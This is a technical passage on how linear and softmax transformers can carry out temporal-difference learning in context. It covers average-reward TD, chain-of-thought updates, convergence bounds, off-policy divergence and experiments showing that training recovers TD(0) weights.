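| 3 | 0.25, 0.906 | −0.004, 0.664 | 0.504, 1.008 |
| True value | 0.667, 1.333 | 0.667, 1.333 | 0.667, 1.333 |

For any λ above 0, the first layer uses each reward to update the estimates of all earlier states, so the reward's effect does not have to move back one transition per layer. But the order of the columns now matters. Shuffling the transitions or combining several trajectories would give states credit for rewards they did not lead to.

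### Average-reward TD needs two estimates at once

Some tasks continue indefinitely and give no reason to prefer earlier rewards to later ones. The usual measure for them is the average reward per step, r̄. As *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes, this average carries no information about which states are better than others. The differential value function supplies that information. It is the expected sum of how far each later reward exceeds r̄, and its TD error is

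δ = R − r̄ + w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)

The agent doesn't know r̄, so it has to estimate both r̄ and w from the same experience. In the two-state example, the true average reward is 0.5 and B is worth 0.5 more than A. If we fix r̄ at 0 and write a and b for the estimated values of A and B, the two TD errors are b − a and 1 + a − b, which always add up to 1. Each layer then raises the sum of the estimates by 0.5, so the estimates grow without limit. In the discounted case, γ would prevent this growth.

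Theorem 3 handles the second estimate with a second attention head and an extra row of zeros in the prompt. The row, which Wang and colleagues call memory, sits below the rewards. The successor features go into the prompt undiscounted. Both heads use the same Q as TD(0), padded with zeros to fit the new row.

The first head reads the reward row. Its mask subtracts a running average from each reward, so transition j contributes Rⱼ − r̄ⱼ, where r̄ⱼ = (R₁ + … + Rⱼ)/j. The second head reads the memory row with the original mask. An output matrix adds the two results and writes them into the memory row, leaving the rewards unchanged. If hⱼ is the memory entry of column j, each layer computes

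Δw = (1/n) C Σᵢ (Rᵢ − r̄ᵢ + hᵢ) φᵢ

hⱼ ← hⱼ + Δw·(φⱼ′ − φⱼ)

The memory entry starts at zero and always equals w·(φⱼ′ − φⱼ), which is the part of the TD error that depends on the weights. The query's entry is again the negative of the value estimate.

The memory row is necessary because the TD(0) construction overwrites the rewards with TD errors. If the averaging mask acted on the overwritten row, then from the second layer onwards it would subtract a running average of TD errors, which include value estimates. The memory row stores the rewards separately, so the first head can average only the rewards.

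The extra components only subtract the average reward. If the prompt already contained Rⱼ − r̄ⱼ instead of the rewards, the single-head TD(0) network would perform the same update on undiscounted features, because the proof of Theorem 1 holds for any numbers in the reward row.

The running average comes from the ordinary online algorithm, where later rewards are not yet available. It suits a batch update less well, because the prompt contains all the rewards from the start, yet every layer reuses the same poor averages for the early transitions. In the two-state example, the running averages are 0 and 0.5, so the first head supplies 0 and 0.5 instead of the correct −0.5 and 0.5. The difference between the estimates for B and A settles at 0.25, half the correct value, and both estimates then rise by 0.125 per layer indefinitely. A mask that subtracted the average over the whole prompt would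 give the correct difference after one layer. Two transitions are an extreme case, and in a long prompt most of the running averages would be close to the final one.

Convergence proofs for the ordinary algorithm are recent. *Asymptotic and Finite Sample Analysis of Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximations with Markovian Noise* (2024) gives the first proof that average-reward TD with a table of values almost surely converges to a fixed point, a question open for over 25 years. In *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove convergence for a related family of algorithms without the earlier proofs' requirement that step sizes depend on how often each state occurs. These results cover learning from a continuing stream of experience, not repeated updates on one fixed prompt, so they don't conflict with the drift in the example.

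### Which of these updates training could have found

When Wang and colleagues trained multi-layer linear transformers, the weights approached those that implement TD(0) rather than residual gradient, even though the same architecture can express both.

The trained networks could not express TD(λ) because their output did not depend on the order of the transitions. The result is therefore not evidence that training would produce TD(0) rather than TD(λ) if the networks could express both. For example, the trajectories A, B, A, C, A and A, C, A, B, A contain the same four transitions but have different eligibility traces, and no choice of P and Q can reproduce that difference. The networks could not express average-reward TD for a similar reason, since its running averages also depend on the order of the rewards.

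Training again with the λ mask supplied would be only a partial test, because the masks are fixed parts of the architecture. Even if P and Q converged to the right values, the designer would have chosen λ and provided the trace. A better test would use a network that can detect the order of its columns and has to learn how quickly credit should decay.

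## Softmax attention, generated tokens and how fast the error falls

The constructions so far all use linear attention and need another layer for every update. Two papers from May 2026 each relax one of these restrictions. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie and colleagues) uses softmax attention. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) keeps linear attention but reuses a single layer, adding each updated weight vector to the prompt as a new token.

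Both papers also prove how fast the estimates converge. The original theorem describes what each layer computes but does not show that a deep network's estimates end up close to the true values.

### Softmax weights as a normalised kernel

After a TD error δ at state s, linear TD(0) changes the estimate for any state q by αδ φ(s)·φ(q). Kernel TD replaces the inner product with a more general measure of similarity between states, called a kernel, and updates the estimates directly instead of through a weight vector. Xie and colleagues use softmax attention as the kernel. If the prompt contains transitions from states s₁, …, sₙ, the update for q gives transition i the weight

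K(sᵢ, q) = exp(φ(sᵢ)·φ(q)) / Σₘ exp(φ(sₘ)·φ(q))

and one step of what they call weighted softmax TD is

v(q) ← v(q) + α Σᵢ K(sᵢ, q) δᵢ

The weights are positive and sum to one, so each estimate changes by a weighted average of the TD errors, with transitions from similar states weighted most heavily.

If the features make each state far more similar to itself than to any other, almost all the weight is split equally among the transitions that start in q. With α = 1, the new estimate is then the average of R + γv(s′) over those transitions. This is the visit-corrected TD(0) that Zhao and colleagues studied, which a fixed preconditioner C cannot produce. The softmax denominator adjusts to each prompt.

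Xie and colleagues describe linear TD as another special case, which is only loosely true because softmax weights are always positive. In linear TD, the inner product of two states' features can be negative, so a positive TD error at one state can lower the estimate for the other.

### Two heads, two memory rows and a shift

The linear construction keeps TD errors in the bottom row and updates them with scores that are linear in γφ′ − φ. This fails with a softmax, because the softmax of a difference is not the difference of two softmaxes. The new construction therefore stores value estimates and computes the TD errors afresh in every layer. Its prompt has d + 3 rows:

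```
       column 1   ...   column n    query
Z₀ = [  φ(s₁)     ...    φ(sₙ)     φ(sₙ₊₁) ]    d rows
     [  R₁        ...    Rₙ          0     ]    rewards
     [  0         ...    0           0     ]    next-state memory
     [  0         ...    0           0     ]    current-state memory
```

After l layers, the two memory rows of column i hold γvₗ(sᵢ₊₁) and vₗ(sᵢ). The value matrix is zero except for its last row, which is

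[ 0 … 0   1   1   −1 ]

Multiplying column i by this row gives Rᵢ + γv(sᵢ₊₁) − v(sᵢ), the TD error. The score matrix is the identity on the features and zero elsewhere, so the attention weights stay the same in every layer. A mask gives the query column a weight of zero.

The first head averages the TD errors with these weights and adds the result to the current-state memory of every column. The second head does the same calculation, shifts each result one column left, multiplies it by γ and adds it to the next-state memory. This gives column i the change in the estimate for sᵢ₊₁, and both memory rows are up to date for the next layer.

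The last transition gets its next-state value from the query column, so the query must be the trajectory's final state. In the linear construction, the query could be any state. However, the bottom row also holds estimates for all the other states the trajectory visited.

The second head largely repeats the first. Xie and colleagues show that one softmax head followed by a fixed shift, an operation borrowed from video-recognition networks, gives exactly the same output. The roles are clearer in this form, where attention averages the errors and the shift matches states with their successors.

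In the earlier two-state example, with one-hot features, a state's score is 1 with itself and 0 with the other state. The softmax weights are therefore e/(e + 1) = 0.73 and 0.27, and the first three layers give:

| After layer | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.448 | 1.052 |
| 3 | 0.551 | 1.199 |
| True value | 0.667 | 1.333 |

A's estimate rises in the first layer, before any bootstrapping, because the softmax treats A and B as partly similar. The estimates approach the true values faster than under linear TD(0) with C = I, mainly because the weights sum to one, which makes the steps larger.

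Xie and colleagues checked the theorem on 50 random prompts. Over ten layers, the network matched the algorithm to numerical precision, and it still did when other functions, such as ReLU, replaced the softmax. In another test, they set the weights of a 15-layer network by hand and ran it on 300 random tasks. Its average error fell as the context grew.

### Generated tokens in place of layers

A language model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it generates before its answer. In the chain-of-thought construction, the intermediate results are successive weight vectors. The prompt has 3d + 1 rows, and after k steps it is

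```
       transitions          start   token 1   ...   token k
     [ φ₁    ...   φₙ         0        0       ...     0   ]    d rows
Zₖ = [ γφ₁′  ...   γφₙ′       0        0       ...     0   ]    d rows
     [ R₁    ...   Rₙ         1        1       ...     1   ]    1 row
     [ 0     ...   0          w₀       w₁      ...     wₖ  ]    d rows
```

with w₀ = 0. The layer's parameters, in blocks of d, d, 1 and d rows and columns, are

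```
P = [ 0    0   0   0 ]        Q = [ 0   0   0   −I ]
    [ 0    0   0   0 ]            [ 0   0   0    I ]
    [ 0    0   0   0 ]            [ 0   0   1    0 ]
    [ αI   0   0   0 ]            [ 0   0   0    0 ]
```

The score between transition i and the last column is Rᵢ + γwₖ·φᵢ′ − wₖ·φᵢ, which is the TD error for wₖ. Multiplying transition i by P leaves αφᵢ in the bottom block. After the residual connection and division by n, the last column of the output is (0, 0, 1, wₖ₊₁), with

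wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢ(wₖ) φᵢ

This is one batch TD(0) update. Here P produces the inner products of features and Q picks out the TD errors, the reverse of their roles in the layered construction. The network appends the new column to the prompt and applies the same layer again. In the two-state example with α = 1, the generated tokens contain the estimates (0, 0.5), (0.125, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.906), the same ones that three layers of the original network produce.

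Earlier generated tokens affect later ones only through the most recent w, because their feature rows are zero and P turns them into zero vectors. They serve only as a record of the calculation, in which anyone can read w directly, whereas in the layered network w is implicit in the TD errors.

This design also avoids the problem with causal masks. In the layered network, every transition has to use information from later ones. Here only the newest column needs updating, and all the transitions come before it, so a causal mask leaves the result unchanged. The number of updates also no longer depends on the architecture, so a one-layer network can perform 100 updates by generating 100 tokens.

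The prompt still has to pair each state with its successor. The generated tokens are also vectors of real numbers, fed back into the input without rounding, whereas a language model normally chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. The construction is therefore closer to running one layer in a loop than to ordinary written reasoning.

### Known transitions: the error shrinks by γ per layer

The first convergence result came from Wang, Chandra and Zhang in 2025, for the layered linear network. They assume one-hot features and a prompt with one column for each state. Instead of a sampled successor, each column holds the average features of the possible next states, calculated from the true transition probabilities. With a step size of 1, each layer computes

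vₗ₊₁ = r + γPvₗ

where P now stands for the matrix of transition probabilities and r for the vector of rewards. As in visit-corrected TD(0), the estimate after L layers is the expected discounted sum of the first L rewards, so the error is the discounted value of everything after them:

v − v_L = (γP)ᴸ v

Averaging over next states cannot increase the largest absolute value, so after L layers no state's error exceeds γᴸ times that value. With γ = 0.9, 44 layers are enough to guarantee an error below 1% of it, but with γ = 0.99 it takes 459. Wang, Chandra and Zhang used 30 layers and γ = 0.9 in their experiments, for which the bound is about 4%. They chose this depth because it gave consistent results without numerical instability.

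There is no sampling error here because the prompt contains the exact transition probabilities. Relying on these probabilities is also the result's main weakness, as Wang, Chandra and Zhang acknowledge, because an agent in a new task rarely has them.

### One sampled trajectory: a floor set by the context

The chain-of-thought paper by Xie and colleagues removes this assumption and allows general linear features. Its prompt contains one trajectory of n sampled transitions, and the network's update is

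w ← w + α(b̂ − Âw)

where b̂ is the average of Rφ over the prompt and Â the average of φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ. If the updates converge, they converge to the solution of Âw = b̂, which is the TD solution for the recorded transitions. The TD solution for the process itself satisfies Aw = b, with long-run averages in place of sample averages. Generating more tokens brings w closer to the first solution, but only a longer context brings the first solution closer to the second.

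The bound has one term for each of these distances. With high probability, for every number of tokens k,

loss(wₖ) ≤ constant × [(1 − αμ/2)ᵏ loss(w₀) + ε²]

The loss is the mean squared projected Bellman error, a quadratic function of w that is zero only at the TD solution for the process. μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A. The first term decays geometrically, by at least a fixed percentage with every token. The second term does not depend on k and, apart from logarithmic factors, is proportional to d/n, the number of features divided by the number of transitions.

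Neighbouring states in a trajectory are not independent, so n transitions carry less information than n independent samples. The proof therefore cuts the trajectory into blocks long enough that the state at the end of a block depends little on the state at its start. The required block length grows only with the logarithm of n, so the error floor still falls almost as fast as 1/n.

It follows that the number of useful tokens grows slowly. Xie and colleagues show that the first term reaches the floor after about

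(2/(αμ)) log(loss(w₀)/ε²)

tokens. Doubling the context roughly halves the floor on the squared error, and only a fixed number of extra tokens is then needed to reach it. Beyond that point, more tokens refine an answer whose remaining error comes from the data.

The floor applies to the distance from the TD solution, not from the true values. If the features cannot represent the true values, the TD solution itself differs from them, and neither more tokens nor more data can remove that difference.

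### The softmax bound needs nearly separate states

For weighted softmax TD, Xie and colleagues bound the largest error over all states. With high probability, after L layers,

max error ≤ (1 − c)ᴸ × initial max error + constant × √(log(constant)/n)

This bound has the same form as the chain-of-thought bound, but its floor falls as 1/√n because the error is not squared. The result holds only if, in each state's update, the softmax gives most of its weight to transitions from that state.

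To see why, let m be this weight for state s, and suppose that no estimate is currently wrong by more than 1. The update removes a share m of the error at s, which leaves 1 − m. Transitions from other states can add up to another 1 − m, and the errors in the next-state estimates can add γ. The new error is therefore at most

2(1 − m) + γ

which is below 1 only if m is greater than (1 + γ)/2. Xie and colleagues assume that m exceeds this threshold by at least c in every state, when the visit frequencies are those of the long run. They call this kernel diagonality.

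With γ = 0.9, at least 95% of a state's attention weight must fall on that same state. For ten equally common states with one-hot features, softmax puts only 23% there. To reach 95%, a state's score with itself must exceed its scores with other states by more than 5.1, but one-hot features give a difference of 1. Larger features or a larger score matrix can increase the difference enough. Since c must be less than (1 − γ)/2, the guaranteed reduction in error is at most 5% per layer when γ = 0.9.

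The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state example, γ = 0.5 and the threshold is 75%. The actual figure is 73%, so the condition narrowly fails, yet each layer still halves the largest error. Without the condition, the proof shows only that the estimates grow by no more than a factor of about 2 + γ per layer, which doesn't mean that they do grow.

Some condition is needed, because if all states had identical features, the attention weights would be equal and so would all the estimates. In the two-state example, both estimates would approach 1, the average of the two true values.

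Another problem is that the constant in front of the floor contains exp(2B²), where B is the length of the longest feature vector. If the sharper scores in the ten-state example come from larger features, this factor is about 29,000, so the theorem is little help in estimating the context length a real network would need. I think this is a weakness of the proof and not of the algorithm, because with very sharp weights the algorithm averages over visits to each state, and that average doesn't become noisier as the features grow.

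The softmax result uses a more realistic form of attention than the chain-of-thought result, which uses linear attention, but it makes more restrictive assumptions about the task. It assumes a finite set of states with very little feature sharing between them, while the chain-of-thought result allows states to share features freely.

### Step size and coverage

The chain-of-thought bound requires α to be at most μ/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In the two-state example, μ = 0.25 and ‖A‖ = 0.75, so the limit is 0.44. This is stricter than necessary, because the updates converge for any α below 2.67, though not for larger values. With α = 1, the value used in the example, each step removes a quarter of the error.

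An ordinary TD program can lower its step size when the estimates become unstable, but in these networks α is part of the frozen parameters, so one value has to suit every task. The safe range for α depends on the scale of the features. If the features in the two-state example were twice as large, A would be four times as large, and α = 1 would make the estimates overshoot by more with each update.

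Softmax weights always add up to one, so rescaling the features cannot enlarge the step in this way. Rescaling instead changes how sharply the softmax separates the states. Doubling the features in the two-state example raises each state's weight on itself from 73% to 98%.

The step size also matters for the 2025 result, because the layer in that proof sums the TD errors without dividing by n. This is harmless when each state has one column, but with sampled transitions, a state that appeared ten times would receive a step ten times as large. The layer therefore needs to average over the transitions, as the original construction does.

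The bounds also depend on how well the trajectory covers the states. The softmax result assumes that the trajectory visits every state. With linear features this isn't necessary, because a state can get its estimate from others with similar features, but the features of the visited states must vary enough to determine all d weights. With one-hot features, a state that never occurs keeps an estimate of zero no matter how many updates follow.

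Rare states also slow convergence. For one-hot features, the chain-of-thought paper's lower bound on μ is (1 − γ) times the share of visits that go to the rarest state. If that share is 1% and γ = 0.9, this guarantees only that μ is at least 0.001. The paper's bound on the number of tokens needed grows as 1/μ² when α is as large as the theorem permits.

### Why TD can diverge on another policy's data

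A trajectory is on-policy if it comes from the policy whose values the network should estimate, and off-policy otherwise. All three convergence results concern the on-policy case. With off-policy data and shared features, TD(0) can diverge even when the step size is small, every state appears in the data, and the features can represent the true values exactly.

Suppose a process has two states, X and Y, with a single feature that equals 1 in X and 2 in Y. A single weight w gives the value estimates w for X and 2w for Y. The policy we want to evaluate always moves from X to Y with reward −0.8 and from Y back to X with reward 1.1. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1 for X and 2 for Y, so w = 1 gives these values exactly.

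The two TD errors are

X→Y: δ = −0.8 + 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8(w − 1)

Y→X: δ = 1.1 + 0.9w − 2w = −1.1(w − 1)

If w is too high, the transition X→Y has a positive error and raises w further. X and Y share this weight, so any change in the estimate for X moves its target 1.8 times as far in the same direction, and the estimate never reaches it. The transition Y→X lowers w with an update of −2.2(w − 1), because the feature of Y is 2. When the two transitions are equally common, this outweighs the update of 0.8(w − 1) from X→Y.

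Now suppose the data come from another policy, which also returns from Y to X but chooses the target policy's action there only one time in ten. The prompt includes only transitions in which the action matches the target policy, so every column is a correct example of the process we want to evaluate. But there are now ten X→Y transitions for every Y→X, and the average update is

(10 × 0.8 − 2.2)/11 × (w − 1) = 0.53(w − 1)

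This moves w away from the correct value. With α = 1, the estimates for X are:

| Updates | Equal numbers of each transition | Ten X→Y for each Y→X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 0.91 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −2.56 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −68 |

A smaller α only slows the divergence. A longer context with the same proportions of transitions does not prevent it either, because Â stays the same. TD diverges here whenever X→Y makes up more than about 73% of the transitions.

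The chain-of-thought paper's proof requires on-policy data to limit the next-state term. In a long on-policy trajectory, the current and next states have the same distribution, so the average squared estimate is the same for both. Since γ is below 1, the discounted next-state term cannot outweigh the current-state term, and A moves w towards the solution. In the ten-to-one prompt, with w = 1, the average squared estimate is 1.3 for the current states but 3.7 for the next states, so the argument fails.

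A linear transformer with the TD(0) weights computes these updates, so it produces the same diverging estimates. Preconditioning cannot prevent this, because with one feature C is a single number, and the network diverges on the ten-to-one prompt if C is positive and on the on-policy prompt if C is negative. A fixed number of layers limits how far the estimates diverge, but the chain-of-thought network has no such limit, and each additional token makes its answer worse.

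One-hot features avoid the problem. Each state has its own weight, so changing one estimate does not directly change its target unless the state can lead back to itself, and then γ makes the target move less than the estimate. With a small enough step size, the updates converge for any visit frequencies, provided that every state appears. A softmax network is similarly stable if the kernel condition holds for the frequencies in its prompt. Both are stable because they share little or nothing between states, so they lose much of the generalisation that makes features useful in large tasks. The softmax can also converge when the kernel condition fails. On the ten-to-one prompt, weighted softmax TD with the same features converges to the true values although only 42% of Y's weight goes to its own transitions, but this one example does not show that it always would.

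Off-policy data are hard to avoid in control. When an agent improves as its history grows, its prompt is full of actions from its earlier, worse policies. If its network used linear TD(0) on the whole history to evaluate its current policy, it would be learning off-policy. It could drop the older transitions, which would raise the error floor, or use residual gradient, which is more stable but biased when transitions are random.

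## When training produces these weights

Wang and colleagues tested whether training produces the TD(0) weights. They trained small linear transformers to predict values on thousands of random tasks, without giving them an algorithm to imitate, and compared the learned P and Q with the constructed ones.

### Learning from random chains

The tasks were ten-state variants of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. From each of the first eight states, the process moved forward by one or two places. From the ninth it moved to the tenth, and from the tenth it jumped to a random state in the chain. Each task had new transition probabilities, rewards and features. Each state had four features, which is generally too few to represent the values of ten states exactly.

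For each task, Wang and colleagues generated one trajectory and slid a window of 30 transitions along it. At each position, the network estimated the value of the state that came just after the window. It then estimated the value of the following state, using a window one step further on. The outer TD algorithm combined the two estimates to update the network's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α (R + γ TF(Z′) − TF(Z)) ∇TF(Z)

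TF(Z) is the network's output for the prompt Z, Z′ is the prompt from the shifted window, and R is the reward between the two query states. Training made about 1.3 million updates, roughly 320 on each of 4,000 tasks, and took 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

The network had three layers, which shared one P and one Q. With four features, each is a 9 × 9 matrix, so there were 162 trainable numbers. In the TD(0) construction with C = I, nine of them are nonzero and the other 153 are zero. Wang and colleagues fixed none of the 162 in advance and started them all at small random values.

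On average over 30 runs, the bottom right entry of P grew and its other entries stayed close to zero. In Q, the upper left block approached −I, the upper right block approached I, and the rest was close to zero. This is the TD(0) pattern, which lacks the two extra blocks found in the residual gradient pattern.

Before comparing the matrices, Wang and colleagues divided each one by its largest entry. Where necessary, they also flipped the signs of both, which leaves the output unchanged. The match is therefore in the pattern of the weights. We can't infer the step size from it, because the step size depends on the scales that the division removes.

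The learned C was a multiple of the identity, probably because all four features had the same symmetric distribution in the generated tasks, so no direction in feature space needed a larger step than any other.

### Other depths and separate layers

Networks with two and four shared layers also learned the TD(0) pattern, and the match improved with depth. The one-layer network instead learned the corollary's Q, without the upper right block. The deeper networks learned this block, which keeps the bootstrapped targets up to date. This is good evidence that they learned TD rather than regression on immediate rewards.

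The result was less tidy when each layer had its own P and Q. The first layer of a three-layer network closely matched the construction, but the upper right block of Q faded in the later layers. The last layer does not need the block, so this is to be expected there. The middle layer is more interesting. If its upper right block is only β times as large as it should be, the errors it passes on are

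R + γ(w + βΔw)·φ′ − (w + Δw)·φ

The prediction then uses the new weights, but the target uses weights somewhere between the old and the new. The network still bootstraps, but from a slightly outdated estimate, so strictly speaking it performs a variant of TD(0).

Wang and colleagues speculate that separate layers can take on slightly different roles while together performing batch TD. As evidence, they show that the untied networks' value estimates, and the weight vectors implied by those estimates, were close to those of ordinary batch TD. This is weaker evidence than a match in the parameters, because different algorithms can give similar answers on the same tasks.

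### CartPole, softmax and recurrent networks

Wang and colleagues tested more complicated dynamics with CartPole, a simulation of a moving cart balancing a pole. They varied the masses, the pole's length, gravity and other physical quantities between tasks. The policy pushed the cart left or right at random. A three-layer network trained on 10,000 such tasks, with 250 transitions in each prompt, again learned the TD(0) pattern, with some noise. This shows that the result is not limited to short chains, although the rewards and features were also random, so the network was not learning about pole balancing itself.

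They also trained a three-layer softmax transformer on the original prompt format. With no softmax construction to compare its parameters against, they compared its behaviour with linear TD's in three ways. The value estimates stayed close to TD's, and the implied weight vectors became more similar during training. But the two responded differently to small changes in the query's features, as expected, because TD's estimate is linear in those features and a softmax network's generally is not. When the tasks guaranteed that the true values were linear in the features, the responses became more alike too. The softmax network's behaviour therefore came to resemble TD's, but these tests can't show whether it computes TD errors.

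A linear recurrent network cannot implement TD(0) in context. It outputs a sum of terms that each depend on only one column of the prompt, but TD(0) has to multiply a transition's reward by the similarity between its state and the query. Wang and colleagues trained a nonlinear recurrent network with three layers of four units. During training, its error fell over the first 1,000 tasks and then stayed low. After training, its error increased as the context grew, so it had not learned to use the extra data.

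This is weak evidence about recurrent networks in general, because four units per layer is very small for a network that has to store an estimate of four value weights while it reads in new transitions of nine numbers each. The recurrent networks in RL² did learn in context.

### Why the tasks have to vary

Wang and colleagues briefly report that their main result requires the tasks to be "difficult" enough. They did not see TD emerge when either the dynamics or the features were the same in every task.

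If both are the same, it is easy to see why. The parameters can then store the dynamics, and the network only has to read the rewards from the prompt. With one-hot features, the values are

v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where P is the matrix of transition probabilities. If D is the diagonal matrix of visit shares, one layer with

C = (I − γP)⁻¹D⁻¹

outputs exactly these values whenever the visit shares in the prompt are equal to D. In the earlier two-state example, with γ = 0.5, this gives

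```
C = [ 8/3   4/3 ]
    [ 4/3   8/3 ]
```

The average of Rφ over the prompt is (0, 0.5), and multiplying it by C gives (2/3, 4/3), the true values. The same C works for any rewards in that process. The network needs no TD errors or second layer, but it would fail if the transitions changed.

If only the features are fixed, a weaker version of this shortcut remains. The network can still recognise each state, and all the chains run in the same direction, so C can store their average dynamics. It is harder to explain the case where the dynamics are fixed but every task has new random features. The network cannot tell from a feature vector which state it belongs to, so no fixed C can store what follows each state. Wang and colleagues do not explain why TD failed to emerge in this case.

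In these experiments, TD emerged when the training tasks were too varied for the parameters to store the answer. A network trained on a narrow set of tasks might perform equally well on them by storing what they have in common, so we can't assume that other networks also learn TD.

### The invariant set

Explaining why training produces the TD weights is difficult because the training algorithm is itself TD, which is not gradient descent on any loss. Researchers therefore cannot study the minima of a training loss, as they can for networks that learn regression from their prompts.

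Wang and colleagues instead looked for an invariant set, which is a set of parameters that training cannot leave once it has entered. They consider a one-layer network and replace each random update with its average over all tasks and trajectories. Their set contains all parameters of the form

```
P = [ 0   0 ]          Q = [ cI    0   0 ]
    [ 0   η ]              [ c′I   0   0 ]
                           [ 0     0   0 ]
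```

where η, c and c′ are any three numbers. The theorem assumes that the features are independent of the dynamics and rewards, and that reordering the features or flipping their signs does not change their distribution.

The result follows from symmetry. Suppose we flip the sign of the first feature in every task. The distribution of tasks stays the same, and so do the outputs of a network in the set, because it uses features only through inner products. But the update to any entry of Q that pairs the first feature with the second changes sign. The average update to that entry therefore equals its own negative, so it must be zero. Similarly, reordering the features shows that all diagonal entries of a block receive the same average update.

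The set is far smaller than the space of all parameters, but it contains much more than TD. For a query q, a network in the set outputs

−(η/n) Σ Rᵢ (cφᵢ + c′γφᵢ′)·φ(q)

With c′ = 0 and ηc negative, the network carries out one step of TD(0). With c′ = −c, it carries out one step of residual gradient. With η = 0, it outputs zero for every state. The theorem does not single out any of these cases, and Wang and colleagues do not establish whether training reaches the set.

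For some tasks, training can even stop at a point in the set that is not TD. Suppose every task has two states that alternate, as in the earlier example, but with random rewards. The features are one-hot, with random signs and in random order, so the theorem's assumptions hold. With two transitions in the prompt, η = 1 and c = c′ = −2/(1 − γ²), the network outputs the true value of both states, whatever the rewards. It also credits each reward to the state that follows it, which works because the states alternate, so that state also comes before the next occurrence of the same reward. The average TD error is then zero, so the average update is zero.

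The theorem also holds when every task has the same dynamics, as long as the features vary. This is one of the cases in which Wang and colleagues did not see TD emerge, so some other property of the tasks, which the theorem does not identify, must also matter.

### The norm of the expected update

Wang, Chandra and Zhang extended the analysis to deep networks with a quantity called the norm of the expected update, or NEU. For a network with parameters θ, it is

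J(θ) = ‖E[δ ∇TF(Z)]‖₁

where δ is the outer TD error and the norm adds up the absolute values of all entries. J is zero exactly when the average training update is zero.

They prove that J approaches zero at the TD(0) weights as the number of layers L grows. The proof covers networks whose layers share their parameters, with one-hot features and prompts that contain the exact transition probabilities. The average outer TD error is at most γᴸ times the largest reward, because each additional layer brings the estimates closer to the true values. The gradient grows at most about as fast as L², and γᴸ shrinks exponentially, so the product of the two bounds goes to zero.

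This result concerns very deep networks. With γ = 0.9, the leading term of the product, γᴸ(L² + L)/2, first rises with depth and falls below its one-layer value only at nearly 80 layers. The experiments in the same paper used 30 layers, and the original experiments used at most four.

Because J is never negative, Wang, Chandra and Zhang call the TD weights a global minimiser of the pretraining loss in this limit. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because J measures how far the average update would move the parameters, and the training algorithm is not designed to reduce it. The length of an ordinary gradient also reaches its global minimum at every saddle point and maximum of a function.

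Other parameters also minimise J, and some are useless. If P and Q are both zero, the network outputs zero for every state. The output's gradient is also zero, because the output changes only when both matrices are nonzero. J is therefore exactly zero at any depth. Wang, Chandra and Zhang exclude this case by fixing the bottom right entry of P at 1. They also hold every entry of P outside the bottom row at zero, along with the row and column of Q that would use the rewards.

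Even within this restricted space, the TD weights are not the only minimiser. Any network that outputs the correct values has an average TD error of zero for every prompt and query, so J is zero regardless of how the network computes them. The prompts in the proof contain exact averages over the next states, which removes the double-sampling bias from residual gradient. A deep network with the residual-gradient weights therefore also converges to the true values if the step size is small enough. Its gradient grows no faster than the number of layers, so J approaches zero for the same reason as with TD. The theorem therefore cannot explain why training produced the TD weights rather than the residual-gradient weights.

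A more likely explanation is speed, since TD(0) converged faster than residual gradient in the two-state example. The difference disappears in the limit of infinite depth, where both errors go to zero, but it is large in a network with three layers. Any training method that rewards accurate predictions should therefore favour the faster algorithm in such a network. Residual gradient has the further disadvantage of being biased when transitions are sampled. Wang and colleagues note that their result fits the common view among researchers that TD usually works better.

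### Training on Monte Carlo returns

Wang, Chandra and Zhang tested whether TD appears inside the network only because TD is also the training algorithm. They trained one group of networks with multi-task TD, as before. For the other group, they replaced the bootstrapped target with a Monte Carlo return over 200 further steps.

Each network trained on 20,000 random chains. In both groups, the weights averaged over 20 runs matched the TD(0) construction apart from mild noise, which also looked very similar between the groups. Although the networks had trained on prompts with exact transition probabilities, their errors on ordinary sampled trajectories fell as the context grew.

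A network trained on complete returns still learned to bootstrap, which is the best evidence so far that the inner algorithm is not a copy of the outer one. This is probably because the Monte Carlo and TD targets have the same average when the value estimates are correct, so training on either favors accurate predictions, and repeated TD updates are an effective way for this architecture to make them. Wang, Chandra and Zhang also prove the NEU result for Monte Carlo training, with the same limits on what it implies.

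### Softmax attention and chain of thought

The softmax paper by Xie and colleagues proves a similar theorem for weighted softmax TD, this time with sampled trajectories. Its bound on J contains the terms from the convergence theorem, which shrink with depth and context length, and one more:

constant × L(2 + γ)²ᴸ/n

The context length n must therefore go to infinity before the depth L does. With γ = 0.9, each extra layer multiplies this term by more than eight. For ten layers, n would have to be well above 10 billion to make the term small, even if the constant were 1. The theorem also requires the kernel condition to hold in every task, so that nearly all of each state's attention goes to its own transitions. Xie and colleagues also prove that the weights in their chain-of-thought paper are a global minimiser, and report that these weights emerge in controlled experiments.

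In the softmax experiment, the network had three shared layers, four features and only ten transitions in its prompt. Xie and colleagues fixed many of the weights at zero, which left 30 of 98 entries trainable. These were the two rows of the value matrix that write to the memory and the block of the score matrix that compares features with features. The network could not overwrite its features or rewards, and its attention could depend only on the features. A fixed shift also matched each state with its successor. Training still had to set the score matrix to compare each feature with itself, and the value matrix to add the reward and the discounted next value and subtract the current one.

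The learned weights showed both patterns, but Xie and colleagues took them from the point in training where they most resembled the construction, then averaged them over five runs. The result shows that training passes close to the TD weights, but not that it stays there. Their score for the value matrix is also lenient, because it covers the signs and relative sizes of the three coefficients that form the TD error but leaves out the other trainable entries.

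The score matrix was close to diagonal under a wide range of conditions, but the three coefficients took on the right signs and similar sizes only after each column's attention was sufficiently concentrated on itself. Xie and colleagues suggest that the network needs this concentration before it can learn the TD error. This is plausible, because attention that spreads over unrelated states mixes their errors, but the evidence is a correlation across training.

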